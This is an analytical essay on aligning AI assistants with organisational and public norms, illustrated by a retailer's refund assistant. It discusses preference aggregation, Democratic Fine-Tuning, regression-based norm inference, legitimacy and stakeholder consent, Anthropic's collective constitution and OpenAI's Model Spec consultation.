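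Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that "preferring" something can mean being disposed to choose it, liking it, or judging it better all things considered, and that a ranking doesn't record which. It also leaves out people's reasons, which a model needs to extend their judgements to new cases. Two workers might both prefer part credit to refusal for a shirt returned late, one because the customer was polite and the other because the parcel came late. They would disagree about a rude customer whose parcel also came late, but their rankings don't predict this.

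In another of their examples, a company asks users whether they would personally enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. This is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but poor evidence of what the model ought to do, since it doesn't account for the law or the people who own the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto, no matter how many users disagree.

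In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add that preference data can't separate a person's values from the pressures that person faces. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or other people's expectations. They also suggest that a rule may be a norm because a community practises or accepts it. Individual preference rankings don't contain this fact about the group.

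The argument shows that preferences can depart from norms, not that they usually do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still treat preferences as evidence of norms. They also accept training on a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. A refund assistant is also a narrow system, so the objection applies less strongly to it than to a general-purpose chatbot. But a shopper who trades quality against cost is spending her own money, whereas a refund policy determines whether money goes to the customer or stays with the owners.

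### Asking annotators about the norm

An obvious reply to this objection is that developers could ask annotators what the norm is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that developers already do something like this. The contractors who trained InstructGPT judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Much of what the industry calls preference data therefore consists of judgements against a standard. On this view, the objection applies more to how the training is usually described than to the training itself.

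In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that annotators label the same objects differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether the object breaks a rule based on those facts. Using the factual labels to train a model to judge violations introduced a notable error. Suppose a retailer asks staff only whether each parcel came back late, then lets software apply the deadline. The finding suggests that staff would answer differently if asked "Did this request break the returns policy?", and the assistant needs the answers to that question.

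Annotators who are asked the right question can still answer it wrongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss annotators who judge whether text is harmful, which is already a question about a standard. If most of the annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, the majority will approve harmful text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose choosing annotators from the people most directly affected, who tend to know more about the effects. For the refund assistant, this would mean asking customers whose late returns were refused, as well as the staff who refused them.

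Judgements about norms can also conflict when a company combines them. Suppose three managers agree that the assistant should refund a late return if the customer had a good reason and the shop can resell the item. They then consider one request.

| | Good reason? | Fit to resell? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
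| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, a majority of the three managers thinks the request meets it, so the agreed rule requires a refund. But a majority also thinks the assistant should refuse. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. All three managers answered honestly, applied the same rule and set aside their own tastes. The assistant learns to refuse if the company trains it on their verdicts, but learns to give the refund if the company collects their views on each condition and then applies the rule to the majority views.

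So the direct question removes one source of error, workers reporting what they would enjoy, but the company still has to merge answers that differ.

### Standards for a role, agreed by stakeholders

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the sum of preferences with standards suited to the AI system's role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. A good general assistant, for example, would admit when it is unsure what someone wants and refuse to harm others on that person's behalf. At the retailer, managers, staff and customers might all accept that the assistant should give the true reason for a refusal and pass cases of hardship to a person, even if they disagreed about how many days' grace to allow.

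This is attractive in practice mainly because stakeholders need to settle only some requirements, instead of ranking every possible reply. But someone still has to interpret their wording. Edelman and colleagues describe a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to "be helpful" could justify giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. "Hardship" could be just as ambiguous at the retailer, since a customer who was in hospital and one whose holiday overran might both claim it.

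The number of days is harder, because each extra day moves money from owners to customers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several ways to proceed when stakeholders don't agree. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own, but the retailer and its customer can't both keep the price of the same shirt. Designers can also use terms that the parties would hypothetically accept, but this depends heavily on who imagines the agreement. A finance manager who pictures reasonable customers will probably picture them accepting the deadline. The proposal narrows the dispute, but the retailer will need another procedure for the part that costs money.

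### Norms that change

Even a clear and honest survey answer describes the norm only as it stands that day, and later disputes can change it. For example, when a customer who had been in hospital asks for a refund, staff and managers may argue and end up with an exception for illness that none of them had thought of before. A survey the previous month would have missed the exception because it didn't yet exist.

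Preferences also shift for worse reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people adapt to the options they have, sometimes in oppressive conditions. Support workers who lose marks for every full refund may come to believe that refusing is right, and a later survey would accurately record this as their sincere opinion. Edelman and colleagues argue that a ranking can't distinguish this change from one that staff reached through careful thought, because it contains no reasons. They suggest checking whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. An exception for illness would easily pass that test, while a habit picked up from the bonus scheme probably wouldn't.

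The assistant may change the norm it learned. Bate and Lloyd (2026), in *AI can slowly shift an organisation’s core principles*, describe "value drift", in which people adjust their idea of good work to what the technology makes easy. A sole trader who answers customers with generative AI may come to think good service means an instant reply rather than careful judgement. Bate and Lloyd argue from examples like this and report no measurements. But a company that retrains its model has a particular reason to worry, because once the assistant handles most late returns, most new records are its own decisions, and training on them would confirm the original survey.

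A written policy also fixes a rule at a particular date. This is partly desirable, because customers benefit from a rule that lasts long enough for them to rely on it, provided people can see the rule and reopen it. Bate and Lloyd recommend that organisations periodically review decisions made with AI in areas such as hiring and customer communication, and look for changes in what people there mean by fairness or care. The retailer could send a small share of late returns to staff who haven't seen the assistant's answer. Where their decisions differ from the assistant's, the reason might be a mistake or a change in the norm.

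### Democratic Fine-Tuning

Another response is to collect the reasons behind people's preferences and train on those. The Meaning Alignment Institute developed a method for this, Democratic Fine-Tuning, with a grant from OpenAI. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) reject averaging people's values because those values improve as people meet new situations, and an average would discard what the quickest learners have found out.

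They define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them beyond getting the choice made. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open and wants one where they can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects what the person cares about in the friendship.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews each participant about a difficult request that a user might send to ChatGPT. It asks what the participant would pay attention to in responding, then asks about people they admire or choices they have made. It uses the answers to write a values card, which has a title, a short instruction and a list of things to attend to. One person's "honesty" might become a card about matching claims to the evidence, while another's might become a card about noticing how listeners could misread one's words. Participants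 can ask for changes until the card suits them.

The moral graph then connects the cards. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and participants say whether this person became wiser. If enough of them say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the kind of situation it applies to. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, identifies the leading values. An arrow counts for more when other arrows already point to the card it starts from.

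For the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people who matched the American population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three requests: a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, or someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% finished with a values card. After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. On the homework question, for example, participants judged that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser.

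Participants liked the process. The researchers showed them their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their card's position was fair. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. Of 71 possible links with enough votes to consider, the institute dropped only two because people disagreed about which value was wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, with 300 people each, using the method behind collective constitutional AI, in which participants submit statements and vote on them. Democratic Fine-Tuning scored higher on every question about how participants saw the process. One statement that won support in earlier work with the voting method, "The AI should be fun", gives a model very little guidance.

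One result bears on whether the graph can find expertise that a vote would miss. Among people who said they had considered or had an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' judgements came in, this card rose under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers had hoped for this pattern, but it comes from only one card on one question.

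The stories may partly explain the agreement. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants were likely to approve after reading a persuasive account of, for example, a parent discovering curiosity. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that more work is needed to measure it. The cards may also be vaguer than the researchers suggest. When participants picked wise values for their own question from a mixed set, they chose cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalise. But the rates would also be similar if many cards were general enough to suit almost anything, which would count against the claim that they give precise guidance.

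The method can leave out disagreements about norms, as a transcript in the paper shows. A participant who considered abortion murder received a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this for Christians only, saying that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with the participant, but the institute's stated goal was one model that worked for everybody. The participant repeated the condition, and the chatbot thanked them and closed the interview. The participant's objection concerned how an assistant should treat other people, which is a question about a norm, but the chatbot treated it as a statement about personal values.

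Klingefjord and colleagues say that their idea of a value differs from a norm. The method could still help the retailer understand the reasons for its disagreement. The finance team might produce a card about fairness to customers who returned things on time, and the support team might produce one about listening to someone in difficulty. Both teams might accept that it is wiser to hear the customer's reason before applying the rule. None of these cards sets a limit on how late a return can be. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023) warns against using the process to decide who should win and lose, which is partly what a dispute over refunds is about.

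Participants also judged the process without seeing a model trained on its results. The Meaning Alignment Institute later released *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a fine-tuned model that, according to its page, marks the parts of its answers inspired by a particular value. The institute trained it on synthetic conversations, not on the 500 participants' graph, and no paper accompanies it. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues, who include all three of the method's inventors, described approaches of this type as "still mostly theoretical".

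### Inferring norms from past decisions

Staff may reliably follow a norm but struggle to describe it, even in a good interview. The organisation's past decisions offer another way to find it. In *Whose Alignment?*, Niklas Weller and Emilio Barkett estimate how an organisation weighed the facts of its past cases and compare this with how AI models weigh the same facts. They prompted existing models without fine-tuning them, so their results show how models weigh the facts before a company fine-tunes them and how far instructions can change that.

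They represent each case as a list of facts and fit a logistic regression, a formula that gives every fact a weight so that the weighted total predicts the decision. They do the same for the model's decisions on those cases. If the organisation's weights are a₁, a₂ and so on, and the model's are b₁, b₂ and so on, the similarity between them is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

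This equals 1 for identical relative weights, 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose the retailer's staff gave a weight of −0.8 to lateness and 0.6 to a good excuse. A model with weights of −0.6 and 0.8 has a similarity of 0.96 to theirs. A model with weights of −0.8 and −0.6, which counts a good excuse against the request, has a similarity of 0.28. On requests without an excuse, the second model would decide much as the staff do, and a company that checked only those decisions would miss the difference.

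The first study used 1,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. Each case had 45 yes-or-no facts on matters such as delay and access to a lawyer. The ten models, all older than the current generation, differed greatly.

| Model | Similarity to the court |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 |
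| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.750 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.710 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 |
| Mistral Large | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.062 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 |

Neither price nor performance on general tests predicted a model's place in this list. Models that weighed the facts more like the court also reached its decisions more often, with a correlation of 0.85. Showing the models how their own weights differed from the court's raised Claude Haiku's similarity by 0.755 but lowered Grok's by 0.346, so it was less dependable than stating the court's weights in the prompt.

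The formula simplifies the court's decisions. Given one case with a violation and one without, it identifies the case with the violation about 71% of the time, so it leaves out much of the judges' reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini, which ranked first, also extracted the facts from the judgments. This could have given it an advantage, though Grok, which had no such advantage, did almost as well.

The second study tested five of the models on German consumer credit, using 20 facts about each applicant. The models' similarity to the past record ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks, they were right between 44% and 54% of the time, about what chance would give, while the formula fitted to the record reached 71.5%. Models with similar accuracy still differed widely in how many applicants they rated good risks, from 5.5% for DeepSeek to 68% for GPT-5.4-mini.

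In the past record, sex and personal status, which the data combine, had a weight of 0.16, as did an applicant's housing. Being a foreign worker had a weight of 0.13. These weights show how much a fact counted, not whom it favoured. Weller and Barkett then told the models how strongly each fact had counted in the past. The table gives the five models' average weights before and after.

| Fact about the applicant | Before | After |
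|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Length of loan | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Size of loan | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Sex and personal status | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Foreign worker | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The models took up the ordinary financial facts but not the other two. Weller and Barkett suggest that the supplier's training against discrimination may be working as intended, but they can't rule out that models are poor at adopting an arbitrary policy. Some of the fall in weight for foreign workers may also be arithmetic, because the weights are shares and a rise in some leaves less for the rest.

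It is doubtful that these data record a bank's policy. *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, says that the loans date from 1973 to 1975 and that the widely used version, which Weller and Barkett cite, has severe errors in how it codes the facts. The documentation for *South German Credit Data* calls the good-or-bad label a "credit risk outcome", and the sample consists of actual loans. The label may therefore show how loans turned out rather than what loan officers decided. If so, the weight of 0.13 describes a statistical link between being a foreign worker and loan outcome, and the models' low scores are little evidence of whether they can follow a bank's policy. The court study doesn't have this problem, because its labels are the court's own decisions.

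### Why matching past practice can reproduce discrimination

A similarity score does not measure whether the organisation should have weighed a fact as it did, regardless of what the credit data record. If loan officers marked foreign workers down, a model that ignored nationality would score lower than one that also marked them down.

Fine-tuning on such a record would probably reproduce more of the discrimination than prompting. In the credit study, the models' existing tendencies seem to have limited the prompt's effect, but training a model to imitate past decisions changes those tendencies. It rewards the use of any fact that helps predict the decision, whether that is the length of the loan or the applicant's sex. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data may not help if the model can infer it from other facts, such as occupation.

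The same could happen at the retailer without anyone intending it. Suppose support staff accepted 80% of late returns from customers who wrote fluently and 50% from customers who didn't, although the two groups' reasons were equally good. No policy mentions fluency, and no manager would defend the difference. An assistant that matched the record exactly would repeat the 30-point gap across all its customers. Removing customers' names would not close the gap, because the assistant would still see how fluently they wrote.

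Staff who favoured fluent writers would be unlikely to approve of a colleague who admitted to doing so, which makes the pattern a regularity in their choices, not a norm. To learn which parts of its record staff accept as a standard, the company needs other evidence, such as what they say when they see the pattern.

Decisions can still reveal things that surveys and interviews miss, since few people would report favouring fluent writers. Weller and Barkett propose using their method to audit a model when the past policy is contested, and to align a model with that policy only when it is sound. They add that an organisation has to choose between its historical practice, its stated ethical commitments and current regulation when these conflict. An audit like this should rely on the model's decisions and not its explanations, because the two can differ. Claude Haiku labelled foreign-worker status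 as highly important in 56.8% of credit cases, which did not match the weight it gave that status in its decisions.

Before training on its refund record, the retailer could estimate how much weight staff gave each factor in their decisions. If it found that staff had waived the deadline for illness, managers could write that exception into the policy. If staff had waived it for customers who wrote fluently, the company could have staff decide those cases again from a plain summary of the facts, and train on the new decisions.

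## Whether counting stakeholders' preferences makes the result legitimate

Suppose the retailer has surveyed its staff accurately and fine-tuned its assistant to decide late returns exactly as they think it should. A customer who is refused a refund could still ask why the shop's employees get to decide what happens to her money. An accurate survey doesn't answer that question, which is about legitimacy. A decision procedure is legitimate if it gives people reason to accept its results even when they disagree with them.

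### Three separate claims

A company that trains a model on stakeholders' preferences may claim that the model reflects their views, that they had a fair part in deciding how it behaves, or that the company had the right to make that decision. Words such as "representative" and "democratic" make these claims hard to tell apart, but each can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose the law entitles customers to a refund for a shirt that arrived torn, however long after the shop's deadline they return it, but lets the shop set its own terms for late returns from customers who have changed their minds.

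| What happens at the retailer | Reflects stakeholders' views? | Fair part in deciding? | Right to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer guesses that credit is fair for torn shirts, and most staff and customers happen to agree | Yes | No | No |
| Staff and customers vote for credit for torn shirts, under rules they all accepted, but the trained assistant still refuses | No | Yes | No |
| Managers alone set a deadline for unwanted shirts, which most staff and customers think too strict | No | No | Yes |

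In the first two cases the shop owes the customer money, and a vote by other customers can't cancel that debt. Many shops set their policies the way the third case describes, and few people would call that an abuse of power, even if they wanted a longer deadline.

Choosing between Borda and Copeland, or hiring more annotators, is relevant mostly to the first claim. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither RLHF nor constitutional AI gives political legitimacy to answers on which people reasonably disagree, according to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that a training method shouldn't be expected to provide legitimacy. RLHF can put norms into a model whether experts, managers or a public vote chose them.

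The reply seems right, but it doesn't help a company that hopes to gain legitimacy from the training itself. Training on 220 people's comparisons can't be called democratic or undemocratic until someone explains why those 220 were chosen and what they had agreed to decide. According to *Position* (2026), a model "aligned to aggregate preference" follows whichever preferences the annotation budget happened to cover.

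### What managers may decide alone

The case for leaving the decision to managers starts from ownership. The retailer pays for the assistant and the refunds, and its owners can dismiss managers who get the policy wrong. In a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that managers are the owners' employees and should run the business as the owners wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He added that managers who spend company money on social causes are in effect taxing other people, though nobody elected them. The same objection would apply to a support team that voted for full refunds.

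The rival stakeholder view, which the philosopher R. Edward Freeman developed in the 1980s, holds that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the company. It mainly concerns whose interests managers should serve, though people sometimes assume it also gives stakeholders a vote. A manager could give customers' welfare a lot of weight without ever speaking to a customer. Someone who holds the shareholder view could also consult everybody, because good advice can increase profits. The two views disagree about what a business is for, and neither settles who may set its refund policy.

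Steingrüber and Baum examine an argument about coercion. They point out that a supermarket selling only vegan food, or a bowling club with a dress code, restricts people without coercing them, as long as they can easily go elsewhere. Likewise, an AI assistant that won't help someone buy meat doesn't coerce her if she can use a different assistant or do the shopping herself. If that assistant were the only practical way to shop, she would no longer be free from coercion.

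This gives managers a strong claim to decide much of what fine-tuning changes. The retailer may choose whether its assistant is brisk or chatty, and may keep it from discussing competitors' prices. A customer who dislikes the result loses very little by leaving, but the managers' claim weakens as leaving gets harder.

### Employees and consent under dependence

A support worker can't choose a different AI assistant if her employer requires a particular one. She also has to deal with the customers it refuses, and her monthly review may depend on following its advice. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is usually a more pressing concern than authority, since an assistant that refuses a request hasn't given anyone an order. Both concerns can arise at work, because an employer can deploy an assistant that assigns shifts or tells staff to reject a refund.

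Whether employees should have a say in training the assistant depends partly on what moral rules at work are for. If the rules are only there to stop employees acting against managers' interests, letting staff help train the assistant would look like letting them write the rules meant to restrain them. Broestl and colleagues prefer a broader view, on which managers also have duties to their staff, and this fits much better with a duty to consult. Broestl and colleagues don't draw that conclusion themselves, but they observe that most employees see only a chat window and can't access the settings behind it.

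Managers can reply that employees consented when they took the job, knowing they would have to follow reasonable instructions, and that a refund policy is one. This is a fair answer to someone who joined last month and was told about the assistant at her interview. It is a weaker answer to someone who has worked there for ten years and has just learned that the assistant will now decide her cases. If she has a mortgage, she may agree because she can't afford to lose her job.

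Anonymous surveys make it safer for an employee to give her honest opinion, but she still depends on her employer and will have to work with the assistant even if the company ignores what she said. If this dependence always invalidated consent, no employee could validly agree to a salary or a start time either, which is hard to believe. How much her agreement counts depends on how much she would lose by refusing. A worker with three other job offers would lose far less than one in a town with a single large employer. Employees who negotiate through a union or elected representatives can also refuse together, which would hurt the employer, so their agreement counts for more than if each had agreed separately.

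None of this supports letting staff make the whole decision. They have a good claim to influence the rules they must apply and defend, but a much weaker claim to decide alone how much of the owners' money to give away.

### Customers and other outsiders

A customer can compare returns policies and choose another shop before she buys the shirt, but once she has paid, only this retailer can refund her. Managers will answer that she accepted the returns deadline when she placed the order. That argument has some merit if the website showed the deadline clearly, but less if the written policy promised "reasonable flexibility" and the company later trained the assistant to allow none.

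Competition also protects her only if shops differ from one another. If most retailers built their assistants on the same supplier's model and kept its default priorities, she might get the same refusal everywhere. Steingrüber and Baum recommend safeguards against monopolies in AI and against systems that are "too uniformly aligned", because real alternatives make coercion less likely, whoever wrote the norms.

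The common slogan that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is too broad. A retailer's generous refunds may take sales from a rival shop, but hardly anyone thinks the rival should help to set them. The customer has a better claim because she is bound by the decision, which determines whether she gets her money back. So does someone who received the shirt as a gift and never agreed to any terms. A sensible rule might be that a company owes outsiders more say the more they stand to lose from its decision and the harder it is to avoid. For refunds on late shirts, that could mean putting a few customers on a panel and providing a proper way to complain. A hospital that used a model to schedule operations would owe its patients much more say.

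### Gabriel's fair principles

Steingrüber and Baum argue that when people reasonably disagree about a norm, such as a refund policy, a company can't justify its choice by proving it right. This leaves a "justificatory gap", which supporters of a democratic approach hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) had already proposed that designers look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, instead of looking for the true morality to build into AI.

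Gabriel considers three ways of finding fair principles. One is to look for values that most moral traditions already share, such as basic human rights. Another borrows the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will hold in society. The last is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar method. Human rights offer little guidance on whether a shop should accept a shirt returned late. The veil is more useful, because someone who might turn out to be the shop's owner, the support worker or the customer in hospital would probably want a firm deadline with an exception for emergencies. The veil doesn't clearly settle whether the deadline should be 15 days or 30, so that would go to a vote.

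In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling apply this to the industry's two most common aims, which are following the user's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both aims leave out too much and rest on the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system to the people it affects. Fair processes, they argue, would instead produce principles suited to each context. For the refund assistant, being helpful to the customer is different from being helpful to the retailer, and "helpful, honest and harmless" doesn't specify which comes first.

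This is a demanding standard for a clothes shop. In an essay on justice, Gabriel ties the duty of public justification, and special attention to the worst-off, to where a system is deployed. A company could reasonably accept the standard for a model that screens job applicants and still think it excessive for one that handles clothing returns.

Steingrüber and Baum raise two further difficulties. First, a vote needs rules, and the losers can ask what justified those rules. At 412 Food Rescue, participants suggested how many votes each group should get, but the researchers decided to average the suggestions. In practice this questioning has to stop somewhere, and it can reasonably stop at a rule that every group accepts before it knows who will win. Second, people who disagree deeply may agree only on something too vague to guide a model, and someone would then have to supply the details,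 such as the number of days, without their agreement.

They conclude that experts alone or a public vote alone may not be enough, and suggest combining the two. To set a refund policy, for example, a company's finance team could work out what each option would cost, a lawyer could rule out the illegal ones, and a panel could choose among the rest.

### Groups that lose every vote

Coyne points out that people accept majority rule more easily when they expect to win some of the time. But if the retailer's 120 customers voted together on every question, its 100 employees would lose whenever they disagreed with them, despite making up 45% of the voters. A model trained on the results would follow the customers on returns, delivery charges and missing labels.

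Losing repeatedly doesn't prove that a group has been treated unfairly. If the finance team kept proposing to hide fees in small print and kept losing, it wouldn't be entitled to win. A minority's objection to losing repeatedly is strongest when it has as much at stake as the majority and its position is at least as reasonable, as with support workers who must apply whatever the customers choose.

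One remedy is to require support from each group, not just from voters as a whole. A measure called group-aware consensus multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a proposal. Suppose one group contains 80% of the people and another 20%. If 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller group support a proposal, it has 74% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If 60% of each group support another proposal, it has only 60% support overall but wins with a score of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

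In the refund case, suppose each person would accept either of their first two choices. Part credit would then score 1, because finance, support and customers all have it in their first two, while refusal and the full refund would each score 0. But if customers would accept only a full refund, all three options would score 0 and the measure couldn't be used to choose between them. The company would then presumably keep its existing policy, which suits whoever wrote it. Protecting minorities in this way therefore favours the status quo, because it gives each group something close to a veto.

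### Anthropic's public constitution

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) finds that AI developers' current methods, "with few exceptions", give the public no meaningful part in these decisions. The older of the two exceptions it cites is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the experiment used group-aware consensus to write principles for a model.

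The 1,002 participants matched the American adult population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online discussion tool, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and proposals that scored well with both groups went into a "public constitution".

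Participants largely agreed, and the average proposal scored 0.64. The cut-off was about 0.72, which a proposal could reach with 85% support in each group. The researchers chose that figure because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They also removed proposals that were off-topic or that training couldn't achieve, merged similar ones, and reworded the rest as instructions to the model. Huang and colleagues are open about these choices and tried to limit their own influence, for example by having several people merge proposals independently. However, participants could not appeal if their ideas disappeared at this stage.

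The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It placed more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. Both did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ.

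One result complicates the claim that a model "reflects the public". When Huang and colleagues gave both models questions from opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. They think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, so a model that followed their principles would be less likely to share their politics. A company should therefore specify whether it wants its model to hold its stakeholders' opinions or to behave as they think a model should.

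The exercise gave participants a fairer part in the decision than most annotators get, since they could propose rules as well as judge them. But participants didn't discuss the proposals or see how a rule would change the model's answers. They also didn't decide what to do when rules conflict, because the researchers left that to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the chosen principles govern the model even for users who disagreed with them. Huang and colleagues are careful not to claim that the result expresses the will of the American public.

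Anthropic decided how to use the results of the exercise. Its documentation for Claude 3, released in 2024, reports adding one principle from the exercise, on disability rights. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that the company consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, for the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the reviewers, notes that Anthropic has been open that this constitution does not flow "from the governed". Reviewers like these can improve a document, but they don't represent the people it affects.

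*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues, more sharply, that the document leaves the decisions to Anthropic, and that its thoroughness makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. The criticism has some merit, but critics can at least quote a detailed text, and a shorter one would leave the same questions to training, where outsiders could see even less of how they were answered.

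### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all of them could read English. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices.

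Participants never saw the Model Spec. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses based on its interpretation of the document, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences could have influenced its interpretation. If so, the 80% partly measures agreement between people and a model that had already learned from people. The average also doesn't show whether the disagreement was spread evenly or came mostly from a few countries.

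OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher read the responses and drafted some, and a model drafted others and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. The project looked for preferences that participants shared, and left disagreements among them to later research. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which changes to adopt.

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants supported letting the models tailor political messages to individuals, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants favoured. OpenAI didn't take the final wording back to participants to check that it had understood them.

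### When the sponsor keeps the final word

OpenAI's project is open to the usual objection to corporate consultation, that the company controls the process. OpenAI chose the requests, wrote most of the sample answers, interpreted the results and kept the power to reject changes. A participant who supported a change that OpenAI rejected had no influence on the outcome. Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that companies and governments treated many early experiments as "nice to have" and easily kept them separate from their main decisions.

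OpenAI defends overruling participants on political targeting on the grounds that they judged one answer at a time. Someone deciding whether a single persuasive message is acceptable has no reason to think about ten million of them. This is a good reason to overrule them, and a company that publishes which preferences it rejected, as OpenAI did, is easier to criticise than one that hides them. But if participants' answers count only when reviewers agree with them, the company is using those answers as evidence for its own decision and shouldn't describe the process as the public deciding.

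Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, thinks better corporate procedure can't close this gap. His main example is the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review what its social networks remove. Such a body can make a company's decisions less arbitrary and force it to give reasons, but it can't justify how much power Meta's leaders have over public speech. Abiri wants public law to set binding limits on the rules that AI companies write.

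This argument is about firms whose rules affect what whole societies can read and say. A retailer's power over returns is modest, and contract law already limits it. For such a firm, a promise made in advance may be enough. Managers could promise a panel that it will choose the grace period, between 0 and 30 days, and that they will change its choice only if the cost exceeds a stated sum. The panel would then make a real decision, though within a range the managers chose.

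### A citizens' council to choose constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected people, representative of the country, should decide which constitutions are acceptable for models that the US government buys, instead of leaving this to developers. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. The council would choose three constitutions, and developers would have to train their models on one of them to qualify for federal contracts. Developers could refuse and still sell to other customers, but Frazier expects few to give up the government's business and thinks other large buyers would follow its lead.

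The council would select constitutions written by others. AI developers, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures could propose candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would analyse the candidates, test models trained on them, and suggest amendments if advances in the technology made a constitution outdated. Later councils could keep, amend or replace existing constitutions.

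This answers several complaints about company consultations. The developer doesn't pick the participants, and the choice has consequences but isn't permanent. Allowing three constitutions also leaves buyers some choice, which matters on Steingrüber and Baum's view of coercion. The weak point is who writes the candidate constitutions. If developers wrote every serious candidate, the council would be choosing between companies' ideas, after training on materials supplied by experts from government and industry. The signature route helps, but gathering 100,000 names takes money or organisation.

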